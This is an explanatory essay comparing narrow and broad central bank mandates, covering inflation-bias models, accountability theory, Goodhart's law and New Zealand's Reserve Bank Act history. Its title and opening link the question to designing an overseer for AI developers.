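# Narrow and Broad Mandates for Independent Central Banks, and What They Suggest for an AI Overseer

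## What does a central bank's mandate say, and what makes it narrow or broad?

A central bank is a public institution that issues a country's money and sets the interest rate that most other rates in the economy follow. In most rich countries, the legislature has made the bank independent of the government of the day and set its goals in law. Those goals, and any ranking among them, are the bank's mandate. New Zealand's parliament chose a single goal, stable prices, in 1989, while the United States Congress chose several in 1977 without ranking them. Economists and politicians have argued ever since about which kind of mandate works better and which makes it easier to tell whether unelected officials are doing their job. Anyone drafting a law for an independent body to oversee the developers of the most capable AI systems would face the same choice, but would have no obvious measure of success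 comparable to the inflation rate.

### Interest rates, prices and jobs

When prices rise too fast, the central bank raises its short-term interest rate, and commercial banks pass the increase on to people with mortgages and firms with loans. Households spend less and firms put off investment, so businesses face weaker demand. They raise their prices more slowly and hire fewer people. Higher rates also draw in foreign money, which raises the value of the currency and makes imports cheaper. Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, named the interest rate and the exchange rate as the main channels of monetary policy in his 2017 speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. He added that both have always had winners and losers. Interest rates shift income between savers and those who borrow to invest, and the exchange rate shifts it between firms that trade abroad and firms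 that do not.

Monetary policy works slowly. *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018) reports that the country's central bank came to interpret its target as requiring inflation to settle comfortably inside the permitted band in the latter half of a three-year horizon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) cites the Federal Reserve's own economic model, in which high interest rates can hold employment down for several years. Officials therefore set today's rate using a forecast, and today's inflation reflects their decisions of a year or more ago, along with later shocks to the economy.

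Most economists hold that a country cannot lower unemployment in the long run by accepting higher inflation. It can do so for a few years, however, and over that period a central bank's inflation and employment goals sometimes conflict. Usually one policy serves both goals. In a recession, for example, unemployment is too high and inflation too low, so the bank can cut interest rates. The goals conflict after a shock to supply, such as a war that cuts the world's oil production, because costs rise and growth slows at the same time. Raising rates would then curb inflation but reduce employment, and cutting them would have the opposite effects. The bank has one main tool, so it cannot serve both goals at once, and the wording of its mandate helps determine which it puts first.

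### Why governments gave the decision away

Elected ministers in many countries used to make these decisions. Under New Zealand law as it stood after 1973, the Reserve Bank's task was to "give effect to the monetary policy of the Government". Inflation there ran at around 10 to 15 per cent a year from the early 1970s. Governments sometimes tightened policy, but output and jobs suffered before the benefit arrived, and McDermott and Williams say ministers quickly reversed course. Debelle describes a related temptation, which is that a government gains from an economy that runs hot just before an election, while much of the inflation arrives afterwards. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015) makes a similar argument for independence. It says that keeping inflation low sometimes requires highly unpopular steps, so it helps if the people who take them do not need votes.

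A central bank's target is also easier to hit if firms and workers expect the bank to hit it, because they then set prices and wages to match. Economists have a formal version of this argument, which concerns promises that a government has reason to break once people believe them.

The law can strongly insulate a central bank from government. The European Union's treaties forbid officials of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, to seek or take instructions from any government. In 1998, the UK Parliament took away the Treasury's general power to direct the Bank of England on monetary policy (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025, *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*). It left the Treasury a reserve power for "extreme economic circumstances", which no government has used.

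Independent central banks have always met the democratic objection that they transfer control from elected politicians to unelected technocrats. For this reason, Margaret Thatcher, as prime minister, repeatedly rejected her own finance ministers' proposals for an independent Bank of England. Salib and Ghazaleh suggest that politicians also have a less noble motive for resisting independence, since control over interest rates is useful to a government with an election coming.

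### Who picks the goal and who picks the means

Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A bank has *goal independence* when it sets the ultimate goals of its interest-rate decisions. It could decide, for instance, that steady output mattered more than steady prices. It has *instrument independence* when it is free to choose the means of reaching its goals. New Zealand's bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed the goal and the bank chose how to reach it. A bank ordered to make the stock of money grow at a given rate would have neither kind, since the order settles the aim and almost entirely settles the method.

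Debelle and Fischer favoured New Zealand's arrangement, in which politicians choose the goal, and central bank officials choose the interest rate and answer for the result. Debelle still held that view in 2017.

The distinction is not clean, because a legislature states a goal in words, such as "price stability", and somebody then has to turn the words into a figure. In the United Kingdom the Chancellor, the finance minister, does this at least once a year in a document called the remit, so Salib and Ghazaleh classify the Bank of England as goal dependent. The Federal Reserve and the ECB choose their own inflation figures, which Salib and Ghazaleh count as goal independence. But these two banks only choose how to interpret their goal. Neither could lawfully abandon price stability for something else, and only a change to the treaties could alter the ECB's goal.

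Debelle and Fischer also credited the Federal Reserve with considerable goal independence because its mandate was vague, which seems the more important reason. When a legislature lists several goals without saying how to weigh them, it leaves part of the choice to the officials, intentionally or not.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

Many central banks had no stated goals for most of their history. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, received its first statutory objectives for monetary policy in 1998. Its senior officials had long resisted them, fearing that a written mandate would limit their freedom to act. Written mandates have since come into favour. In *Roles and objectives of modern central banks*, a 2009 chapter for the Bank for International Settlements (which central banks own), Archer examined the laws of 45 central banks and found that price stability was the dominant goal, or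 one of the dominant goals, in 33. He describes the trend as a narrowing, but "narrow" has three different senses, and a mandate can be narrow in one and broad in another.

A narrow mandate can mean that the law contains few goals. New Zealand's 1989 Act, for example, replaced the goals of production, trade, full employment and price stability with price stability alone. Counting goals takes some care. The US statute lists three, "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", but is commonly called the dual mandate.

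A mandate can be narrow because one goal outranks the others. The Bank of England, often described as a single-target bank, has only one inflation target but also has a secondary objective. Under section 11 of the Bank of England Act 1998, the Bank must first keep prices stable. "Subject to that", it must also support the government's economic policy, which includes aims for growth and jobs. The wording closely follows that of the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set up the ECB, but the treaty's secondary objective is far wider. It covers the general aims of the European Union, including balanced growth, full employment, social progress and a better environment.

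A narrow mandate can also mean one whose success outsiders can measure. The target figure they need is often in a document other than the statute. The drafters of the British Act deliberately left out an inflation target so that a later government could tie the pound to another currency without conflicting with the Bank's legal duty.

Canada and South Africa show that a mandate can be narrow in one of these senses and broad in another. The Bank of Canada's law has a very broad aim, "to promote the economic and financial welfare of Canada". Yet the Canadian government and the bank agree on an inflation target of 1 to 3 per cent, with 2 per cent as the midpoint, and anyone can check whether the bank meets it. Archer found that South African law set a single goal, a stable value of the currency, but didn't indicate whether this meant its purchasing power at home, its value abroad, or both. Nobody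 could therefore tell from the law alone whether the bank had met the goal.

The five mandates below come up most often in the debate. The New Zealand entry describes the original law and the first target under it. The other four describe the arrangements set out by Salib and Ghazaleh and by the Congressional Research Service.

| Mandate | How many goals? | Ranked? | Can outsiders measure success? |
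|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1989 | One: stable prices | Nothing to rank | Yes: inflation of 0–2%, which the minister and the Governor agreed |
| United Kingdom | Two: stable prices; support for the government's economic policy | Yes, prices first | On prices: 2%, which the Chancellor sets |
| Euro area | Two: stable prices; support for the EU's general economic policies | Yes, prices first | On prices: 2%, which the ECB sets |
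| United States | Three in the text, two in common usage: employment and stable prices | No | On prices: 2%, which the Federal Reserve sets. No figure for employment |
| Australia, under the law passed in 2024 | Two: stable prices; full employment | No | On prices: 2–3% on average over time, which the bank and the government agree |

Only New Zealand in 1989 was narrow in every column. The British, European and American banks look much alike in the last column, since each has a 2 per cent figure for inflation but no comparable figure for its secondary or companion goal. The Bank of England therefore differs from the Federal Reserve mostly in how its goals are ranked. The ranking also explains why experts can label the same bank differently without being wrong. The Congressional Research Service puts the euro area among the economies with a single mandate, because price stability predominates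 there, while Salib and Ghazaleh classify its mandate as hierarchical.

A combined definition is the most useful for questions of accountability. A mandate is narrow if it has one goal, or one goal that clearly outranks the rest, and if outsiders can measure that goal. By this definition, the mandates of New Zealand, Britain and the euro area are narrow. Those of America and Australia are broad, because the legislature has not ranked the goals and only one of them has an agreed figure. The Federal Reserve declines to set a number for maximum employment because, it says, the level "is not directly measurable" and changes over time for reasons largely unrelated to interest rates. Australia's statute also tells the board to set policy in the way that "in the Board's opinion" best contributes to both goals, so the board partly sets the standard by which it is judged.

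Even a published inflation target leaves room for dispute, because it needs a price index and a deadline. The index can change, as it did in 2003, when Britain moved from 2.5 per cent on one index to 2 per cent on another. The deadline is harder to settle. The British Act sets none for bringing inflation back to target, and Parliament rejected an attempt to add one. The ECB aims at 2 per cent "over the medium term", and New Zealand, which began with a fixed date, also moved to a medium-term aim. This flexibility is sensible because interest rates work slowly, and a bank that rushed back to target after every shock would cause needless recessions. But without a fixed deadline, it is difficult to prove that a bank has missed its target.

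### A standard, an explanation and a consequence

The word "accountability" is looser still. In everyday political use it covers openness, fairness, efficiency and much else. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposes a stricter meaning, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum that has a claim to an answer, such as a parliament, minister, court or auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a great deal of information does not meet this test, since it need not lead to scrutiny by anyone in particular. Consulting the public beforehand does not meet it either, because accountability concerns what an official has already done.

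For central banks, this relationship splits conveniently into three steps: a standard, an explanation and a consequence. Bovens's definition explicitly includes the explanation and the consequence. It implies the standard, since a forum needs something to judge by. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adopts a formulation by the political scientist Olsen in which setting and applying standards is part of accountability.

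New Zealand's 1989 law included all three steps: a standard, an explanation and a consequence. The standard was the 0 to 2 per cent inflation band, set in a public agreement between the finance minister and the Governor. The bank had to explain its policy in regular published statements laid before Parliament, and a board appointed by the minister monitored the Governor's decisions. The Governor alone decided interest rates and could be dismissed for "inadequate performance".

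Scholars disagree about how much of a consequence accountability requires. Debelle and Fischer call a central bank accountable if it must either justify its behaviour or face a penalty for bad results. Bovens requires that a consequence be possible, because otherwise an explanation is only "non-committal provision of information", but he counts informal consequences such as bad publicity or a damaged career. When inflation strays more than one percentage point from target, the Governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor that explains why and sets out a plan. The letter is an explanation, which is enough for Debelle and Fischer. Whether it also meets Bovens's requirement depends on whether having to write it is embarrassing enough to count as a consequence.

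Courts do little to hold a central bank to its mandate. A British claimant must show a sufficient interest in the decision, which is hard to do when an interest rate affects everyone. Even then, judges would review how officials reached the decision, not its economic merits. Salib and Ghazaleh report that American challenges to the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee have failed on similar grounds. Central banks answer mainly to legislatures, ministers and public opinion.

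A narrow mandate sets a standard but doesn't give anyone the job of applying it. Debelle and Fischer compared the two most prominent central banks of their day. Germany's Bundesbank had the clearer mandate but, in their view, very little accountability, because it did not have to account for its behaviour to the legislature. The Federal Reserve had a vague mandate but answered to Congress. They thought each would do better if it became more like the other.

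## Why should one measurable target make an independent official easier to judge?

Accountability requires more than a clear goal, since Germany's Bundesbank had one and answered to hardly anyone. Economists worked out what a clear goal adds to accountability mostly between 1977 and 2008. They started with a question that had little to do with accountability, which was why a competent government that dislikes inflation would keep producing it.

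### The temptation to surprise people

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) traced the puzzle to promises that a government will later want to break. Their simplest case is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be sensible, so they build, and army engineers then put up the dams. Patents pose the same problem. Society gains by promising an inventor a monopoly, but once the invention exists, it would gain by letting everyone copy it.

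In both cases the government does the best it can at each moment and still ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind. Kydland and Prescott's result holds even if officials know exactly how the economy works and want exactly what the public wants.

Inflation fits the pattern because only unexpected inflation raises output. Workers and firms agree on wages and prices in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people.

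Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, turned this into the standard model. They wrote it in terms of unemployment, with zero as the ideal inflation rate, but a version with output and an ideal of 2 per cent works in the same way. The policymaker tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ(output − k)²

Output here is measured in percentage points above or below its normal level. It equals surprise inflation, which is actual inflation minus expected inflation. The weight on output compared with inflation is λ (lambda). The last term, k, is how far above normal the policymaker would like output to be. Barro and Gordon made k positive because taxes and unemployment benefits tend to keep employment below the level that would be best for society.

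Take λ = 0.5 and k = 2, and suppose everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent. If the policymaker delivers 2 per cent, output stays at its normal level and the loss is 2. If she lets inflation rise to 2.67 per cent instead, output rises by 0.67 points and the loss falls to 1.33, so she has a reason to break the promise. But the public can do the same sum, so nobody will expect 2 per cent. They won't expect 2.67 per cent either, because her best response to that expectation is 2.89. Expectations settle only at 2 + λk, which is 3 per cent, because at that level she has nothing to gain from a further surprise.

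At 3 per cent inflation, output is back to normal because nobody is surprised, and the loss is 3. The public has an extra point of inflation and no extra jobs. The policymaker cannot simply return to 2 per cent, because doing so while everyone expects 3 would cause a recession and raise the loss to 4.5.

Economists call the extra point *inflation bias*. It makes officials hard to judge because each decision that produced it was the best one available at the time. A committee that examined the decisions one by one would find no fault, and would see the failure only in the average over many years. The bias can also arise without concern for jobs. Barro and Gordon pointed out that surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt, so a finance minister who cared nothing for employment would feel a similar temptation.

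A good reputation may be enough to restrain the policymaker. Barro and Gordon (1983) explored this possibility in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. Suppose one broken promise makes the public expect 3 per cent inflation for ever. In the example, the policymaker then gains 0.67 once and loses 1 in every later year. Breaking the promise is worthwhile only if the policymaker cares little about later years, as a minister who expects to lose the next election might. Barro and Gordon found that the more heavily policymakers discount the future, the closer inflation comes to the rate they would choose with no promise.

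### Three ways to remove the bias

Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the public's λ is 0.5 but the central banker's is 0.1, inflation settles at 2.2 per cent instead of 3. But after a shock that adds 3 points to costs, this banker would let inflation rise by only about 0.3 of a point, while the public would prefer a rise of a full point and a smaller fall in output. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal appointee puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

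Rogoff (2021) recalls in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* that referees objected to the proposal, telling him that an independent central bank was only a veil, which a government could strip away when it liked.

A second remedy changes the banker's rewards rather than her preferences. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, described a contract that penalises the central bank in proportion to inflation. In the example the right penalty is 2 units of loss for each percentage point of inflation (the general formula is 2λk). This cancels the gain from surprise inflation, so inflation settles at 2 per cent. Because the penalty per point is constant, it doesn't distort the bank's response to shocks. The government needs to observe only inflation and can leave interest rates entirely to the bank.

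This is the strongest theoretical case for judging an official by a single measure, but Walsh stressed that it depends on the banker sharing the public's λ. If she doesn't, a simple penalty on inflation will not produce the right response to shocks, and the contract must be more complicated. Economists have also argued about whether the contract is still the best one if the government cares about its cost. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, replied that the critics' result depends on ignoring the terms a banker would need before taking the job.

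Walsh admitted that such strong incentives may be hard to put into practice. A threat to dismiss the banker if inflation passes some critical level can have the same effect, and it is credible as long as there are other candidates. *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (Walsh, 1995) interprets the Governor's liability to dismissal as a rule of this kind. Ideally, the critical level depends on supply shocks and errors in the price index, and Walsh thought the Act came close to that. But the government could renegotiate the target, which gave it a reason to set the critical level too high. Walsh concluded that the Act reduced inflation bias without eliminating it.

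Walsh explains why a government that can't keep a promise about inflation might still keep a promise about a contract. A government can loosen policy quietly, but it has to repeal a law or announce a new target in public, which does it political damage. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how great that damage would be. The same explanation answers the objection of Rogoff's referees.

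The third remedy is simpler to operate. Svensson (1997), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that the government can give the bank an inflation target below the rate the government wants. In the example, the government would set a target of 1 per cent. The bank, still tempted, would overshoot by λk, or 1 point, and deliver 2 per cent. This works because replacing (inflation − 2)² with (inflation − 1)² adds a constant and 2 units of loss for each point of inflation, which is exactly Walsh's penalty. The target also improves on Rogoff's conservative banker, because it lowers average inflation without weakening the bank's response to shocks.

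A target does not always match the contract this closely. If high unemployment in one year tends to persist into the next, the right target changes with the state of the economy, and even with that changing target, inflation varies too much unless the banker is also somewhat conservative. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England working paper, favours Walsh's contract over Svensson's target when the government is unsure of the banker's preferences. In his 1995 working paper, Svensson acknowledged that banks might exceed their targets on average, but judged targets much easier to implement than contracts.

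That concession complicates accountability. A parliament that took the 1 per cent target literally would reprimand the bank every year for delivering the inflation the public wanted. It would be simpler to tell the bank not to aim for output above its normal level, which sets k to zero and removes the temptation.

### What a judge can learn from one year's inflation

Suppose this has worked. The bank has no wish to push output above normal (k = 0) and everyone expects 2 per cent inflation. Then the price of imported oil jumps and adds 3 points to costs. Output is now equal to inflation − 2 − 3, so keeping inflation at 2 per cent would leave output 3 points below normal. The bank can soften the fall only by letting prices rise faster. The inflation rate that makes the loss smallest is 2 + 3λ/(1 + λ), which depends on the weight the bank gives to output:

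| Weight on output (λ) | Best inflation rate | Output compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3 points below |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2 points below |
| 2 | 4% | 1 point below |

Suppose inflation comes in at 4 per cent and a parliamentary committee summons the governor. If the law had somehow fixed λ at 0.5, the committee could tell her that inflation should have been 3 per cent and that her policy was too lax. But if the law asks for stable prices and high employment without weighting them, she can reply that 4 per cent was the best choice because she valued jobs highly. If she had held inflation at 2 per cent, she could have said that she put prices first. She can defend any result between 2 and 4 per cent in this way, so even if the committee dislikes her choice, it cannot show that she disobeyed her instructions.

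Holding inflation at 2 per cent puts the shock mainly on people who lose their jobs, while allowing 4 per cent shifts more of it to people whose savings and wages lose value.

A mandate with one goal and a short deadline would in effect set λ to zero, so any inflation rate other than 2 per cent would count as failure. To avoid failing, the bank would have to accept the deepest recession in the table. Rogoff, looking back in 2021, called the conflict between credibility and flexibility fundamental. A rule strict enough to convince the public can be too strict for events that its drafters didn't foresee, so some economists have proposed escape clauses for large shocks. In Rogoff's view, central banks were too slow to use an escape clause in the 2008 financial crisis, which made the recession longer and deeper.

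Even if a law fixed λ, the committee would still not know the size of the shock. Inflation of 4 per cent is the best result after a 3-point shock if λ is 2, or after a 6-point shock if λ is 0.5. To tell whether a governor disobeyed the law or faced a large shock, the committee needs an estimate of the shock that does not come from the governor.

Interest rates also work slowly, so a missed target reveals little about whether today's rate is right, as Walsh (1996) noted in *Accountability in Practice*. He took up Svensson's suggestion that outsiders judge the bank by its inflation forecast instead. If the bank publishes its forecasting model, anyone can use it to check whether the current rate should bring inflation back to target. Because a bank might shade its own forecast, Walsh proposed comparing it with private forecasts and with the inflation rate implied by bond prices.

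### The same freedom through a slower return

Defenders of broad mandates have a good reply to the cost-shock example. A bank with a single target can recover nearly all the same latitude by choosing how fast inflation returns to it. Suppose the law sets only a 2 per cent inflation target, but gives the bank two years to restore it after a one-year shock. The bank can let inflation reach 2, 3 or 4 per cent in the first year and still hit its target in the second, so it is still choosing λ through the timetable.

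Central bankers have been fairly open that inflation targeting also takes account of output. McDermott and Williams write that New Zealand's bank, despite its single goal, could reach its target by several paths, and chose among them partly by their effects on output and other parts of the economy. *Reflections on operating inflation targeting*, a 2006 Bank of England speech, describes the bank's aims as meeting the inflation target over the medium term and, usually with less priority, steadying output. The UK government (2013) likewise described inflation targeting as an attempt to limit short-run swings in both inflation and output.

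British inflation rose above the 2 per cent target in December 2009, peaked at 5.2 per cent in September 2011 and was still 2.5 per cent in August 2012. The news agency MNI (2012) reported that Mervyn King, then Governor of the Bank of England, defended the long overshoot as justified to avoid a recession. An official with a dual mandate could have given the same defence. For years, King had been answering the charge that inflation targets ignore output, including in a 1997 speech, *The inflation target five years on*.

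A single target arguably makes this choice harder to see. Faust and Henderson, in *Is Inflation Targeting Best-Practice Monetary Policy?*, argued that inflation-targeting banks often communicate in ways that obscure or even contradict the weight they put on other goals. A legislator reading the law would think the bank had one aim, and would need to study its forecasts to learn how much weight it gave to other goals.

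Still, the freedom is not quite the same, because the bank has to end up at 2 per cent and present any support for output as consistent with getting there. *The Rationale for Inflation Targeting* calls this a form of discipline, because policymakers who want to help the economy now must think about the longer-term consequences. The long-run average of inflation also helps in judging the bank. When k is zero, favourable and unfavourable shocks cancel out over many years, and inflation averages 2 per cent whatever the value of λ. If it averages 3 per cent instead, the bank has either had persistently bad luck or been trying to push output above normal.

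A published inflation figure can expose inflation bias, the fault that led governments to insulate central banks, but it cannot show whether a bank handled a particular shock well. Both points also hold for a bank with two goals if one of them is a figure for inflation, so most of the benefit comes from having a number rather than a single goal. A single goal adds a smaller benefit, because a bank told only to keep prices stable cannot defend a positive k as part of its job, as a bank told to pursue "maximum employment" could try to do.

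### When officials have several jobs

The mandate affects how hard officials work and what they work on, as well as what outsiders can find out. Few public officials earn bonuses for results, but most care about their reputation, which can bring reappointment, a better job or the respect of colleagues. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole used this motive to analyse public agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns* (1999).

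In the model, outsiders cannot see an official's talent or effort, only her results, which also depend on luck. The more a good result improves their opinion of her, the more reason she has to work for it. Suppose talent and luck vary by the same amount. If she has one task, outsiders credit half of any unexpectedly good result to talent. If she has two tasks that call on the same talent, an extra point on one raises their estimate of her talent by only a third of a point, because they also weigh the other result. With four tasks, it raises their estimate by a fifth of a point. Each extra hour of work does less for her reputation, so she puts in less effort overall.

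A vague mission makes an official even harder to judge. If nobody knows which task she has put first, a poor result on one task may mean that she is incompetent or only that she was working on another. Outsiders therefore learn less about her competence from a poor result, and she has less reason to fear one.

This is an argument for giving each agency few tasks and stating them clearly. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom had already identified a danger in following it carelessly when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. She will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or clear thinking, which they don't cover. The stronger the reward for the measured task, the more she neglects the other. It can be better to pay her a flat salary, even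 though this weakens her incentive to teach well in any respect. Another solution is to give one person the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and someone else the rest.

A central bank law is risky if it lists several goals but penalises failure only on the one with a numerical target. Walsh's recommendations reflect this risk. He argued that monetary policy has little long-run effect on anything but prices, so it makes sense to tie a strong incentive to prices, perhaps by letting the government dismiss a governor who misses the target. In the short run, the bank has to trade several objectives against each other and its performance is hard to measure, so he favoured weak incentives, perhaps with some limits on the bank's freedom to act.

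Walsh also gave a reason to be wary of central bankers who ask for a narrow mandate. Rogoff had shown that the public can gain by appointing someone who cares more about inflation than it does. By the same logic, that person would gain by handing policy to someone who cares about inflation even more. If she can choose how her own success is measured, she will choose inflation alone, however much the public cares about unemployment. Walsh thought this might explain why so many central bankers wanted price stability as their only goal. He concluded that the government should have a say in setting short-run targets.

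### When the measure becomes the target

A measurable target can also go wrong. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities start relying on it for control. He was thinking of the money supply, which had looked like a good target because it moved fairly predictably with spending. But banks and their customers found ways around the controls, and the relationship failed. Economists call this Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

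Inflation is less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than most targets. Consumer prices are close to what the authorities care about, whereas the money supply was only a proxy for it. In most countries, a separate statistical office compiles the index, so a central bank can improve the figure only by slowing the rise in prices.

A central bank can, however, argue for a different figure. In 1995 New Zealand's bank was forecasting that consumer price inflation would pass 3 per cent, well outside its target band of 0 to 2 per cent. It increasingly referred to "underlying" inflation, which it calculated itself and expected to peak at 1.9 per cent. Walsh wrote that year that the switch suggested officials could get round the Act's careful provisions for accountability.

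The bank had a respectable reason for the change. The official index included interest costs, so raising interest rates to fight inflation pushed measured inflation up. The new measure protected the bank only until underlying inflation reached 2.1 per cent in the year to March 1996. The finance minister immediately demanded an explanation, and the bank's directors publicly expressed regret. Walsh decided by then that the bank had kept its credibility, largely because it had spent several years meeting the target on the official index. But he thought a target loses some of its value when the body being judged produces the statistic.

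### Which decisions suit unelected officials

Whether a decision should go to unelected officials depends on more than having a good measure. Alesina and Tabellini compared officials with politicians in two papers, both titled *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007 and 2008). In their model, politicians want to win elections, while officials want to look competent to their professional peers. In the first paper, they favour officials for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, especially when it is uncertain who has the ability. In the second, they add policies where politicians think too much about the short term, as with inflation bias, and policies in which powerful interests have a large stake. Politicians do better when the public's preferences are uncertain or likely to change, and when a policy creates losers whom the government ought to compensate through other policies.

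Interest rates meet the first set of conditions well. They meet the compensation condition less well, because a central bank cannot tax those who gain from a rate change and pay those who lose.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, turned such considerations into principles for legislators in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if the legislature can set it a goal that outsiders can monitor, and if the public's preferences about that goal are reasonably stable. Elected politicians must also have a real problem keeping their promises about the goal, as they do with inflation, because otherwise they could do the job themselves. People should be able to expect with confidence that the agency's tools will work, and there should be outside experts able to challenge it. Its officials should not make major choices about the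 distribution of wealth or about society's values.

By that last test, the cost-shock example raises a problem for any central bank whose legislature has left λ open, since the choice between 2 and 4 per cent inflation is partly a choice about who is made worse off. But the consequences of a 3-point shock may be modest enough to leave to officials, even if those of a much larger one may not be.

Tucker would allow an agency to have several missions if they are closely connected, if each involves a problem of keeping promises, and if combining them would produce materially better results than separate agencies could. Each mission should then have its own monitorable objective and its own decision-making committee within the agency, so that outsiders can tell which officials to question about which result.

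## What happened when New Zealand set one target, then two, then one again?

New Zealand is a rare case in which the same central bank has had both a narrow and a broad mandate. Parliament gave the Reserve Bank a single goal in 1989, added an employment goal in 2018 and removed it in 2023. Neither later change altered the inflation target, which makes it easier to isolate the employment goal's effect on interest rates. But the pandemic and a burst of high inflation fell in the same five years, so any difference in interest rates may not be due to the employment goal alone.

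### Keeping future ministers out

Before 1989, the law gave the bank a list of goals and left the government to choose among them. Robert Muldoon, prime minister and finance minister from 1975 to 1984, made full use of that freedom. McDermott and Williams note that governments of the period blamed inflation mainly on wage bargaining and other costs. In 1982, Muldoon's government froze wages and prices to try to stop inflation.

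Roger Douglas, finance minister in the Labour government that took office in 1984, wanted a law that would outlast him. According to Te Ara's *Legislating for independence*, an entry in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, he aimed to "Muldoon-proof" the bank. In 1986 he asked the bank and the Treasury for advice, and they disagreed. The Treasury was inclined to treat the bank like the railways and other state-owned enterprises. The bank replied that it needed more autonomy than a railway to resist a government bent on loosening policy. The argument became so heated that someone threatened a fight, but the bank prevailed on most points.

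Douglas told Parliament in 1988 that no future politician would be able to interfere with price stability "without facing the full force of public scrutiny". He was promising to make interference visible rather than impossible, and that is what the law he passed did.

The target began with a television interview on 1 April 1988, when Douglas said he wanted inflation of around 0 to 1 per cent within a couple of years. By June the bank had widened this to 0 to 2 per cent to allow for flaws in the consumer price index. McDermott and Williams say the original figure was mainly meant to persuade the public that the government would not give up on lowering inflation.

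Inflation had fallen below 5 per cent before the new system began, according to Te Ara, so the 1989 Act cannot account for most of the fall, though it may have helped to keep inflation low.

### The 1989 Act, clause by clause

Under section 8, the bank's primary function was to direct monetary policy towards "stability in the general level of prices". The section did not mention jobs or growth. Section 10 required the bank to have regard to the soundness of the financial system when setting monetary policy, but did not make soundness a goal of that policy.

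Section 9 of the Act required the finance minister to negotiate a new public Policy Targets Agreement with each incoming Governor. The two could change the targets at any time, but only if both agreed. They could have set any target consistent with price stability, including one for total spending in the economy, and did not have to use an inflation figure.

Section 12 let ministers replace price stability with another aim through an Order in Council, a formal decree that had to appear in the official gazette. They had to review the decision every year. The drafters had emergencies such as war in mind. No government had used the power by 2018, when McDermott and Williams wrote.

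Only the Governor risked dismissal. Don Brash, Governor from 1988 to 2002, was surprised to learn that the agreement would be with him personally rather than with the bank. He later recalled the minister explaining that the government could hardly dismiss the whole bank or even the whole board, "but we sure as hell can fire you!"

### The agreement of March 1990

In the first Policy Targets Agreement, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), Brash and the minister defined price stability as "an annual inflation rate in the range of 0 to 2 per cent". The bank had to reach that range by the year ending December 1992 and stay there until Brash's term ended the following August. Each of its policy statements had to include a projected path for inflation over the next five years.

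Most of the text deals with what should happen if a shock affected prices. A change in the national sales tax would automatically lead to a new target if it was likely to affect inflation in 1992 or 1993. A large movement in import or export prices, a natural disaster or "a major disease-induced fall in livestock numbers" would do the same once the bank had reported the likely effect. The minister and Governor would then have 30 days to set a new target, which could allow for the shock's direct effect on prices. The bank would still have to prevent further inflation from workers and firms raising wages and prices to catch up. Ordinary increases in wages or profit margins were not grounds for renegotiation.

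This was a serious answer to the problem that a strict target makes a central bank respond to an oil shock with a deep recession. But the bank was to estimate how much each shock had added to prices, so the official being judged supplied much of the evidence. The agreement guarded against this in one case, by requiring the bank to publish an alternative price index without the distortions caused by housing costs, using a calculation that reputable outsiders could verify.

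From December 1990, new agreements allowed inflation to leave the band after listed shocks, as long as the bank calculated and published their direct effects. The bank found it increasingly hard to decide which items to exclude. McDermott and Williams concede that this left the bank open to the accusation that it was adjusting its calculations to meet the target, although few people accused it of this.

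### A missed target and a Governor who stayed

Inflation was inside the band by 1991. McDermott and Williams date the first breach to June 1995, when bad weather raised the price of fruit and vegetables and inflation reached 2.2 per cent. Underlying inflation, the bank's preferred measure, had also left the band by March 1996. The minister demanded an explanation and the directors publicly expressed regret, but Brash remained Governor for another six years.

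The wording of the Act helps explain why Brash was not dismissed. It allowed dismissal for inadequate performance, which is not the same as a missed target, so someone had to judge whether he had done his job badly. A poor vegetable harvest was not his fault, and dismissal would have been a heavy penalty for missing the target by a tenth or two of a percentage point.

A better case against the bank emerged later. In a submission to an official review in 2000, the bank accepted that it had been slow to see how quickly the economy was picking up in 1992 and 1993, and that it had relied too much on the exchange rate to hold prices down. This evidence would have helped the directors tell bad judgement from bad luck, but it came four years after they needed it.

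Before the end of 1996, a new coalition of the National Party and New Zealand First widened the band to 0 to 3 per cent, so inflation of 2.2 per cent was no longer a breach. The government had renegotiated the target within months of the first real test, as Walsh had warned it might. The bank was content with the change because it had concluded that holding inflation within the old, narrower band would disrupt output too much.

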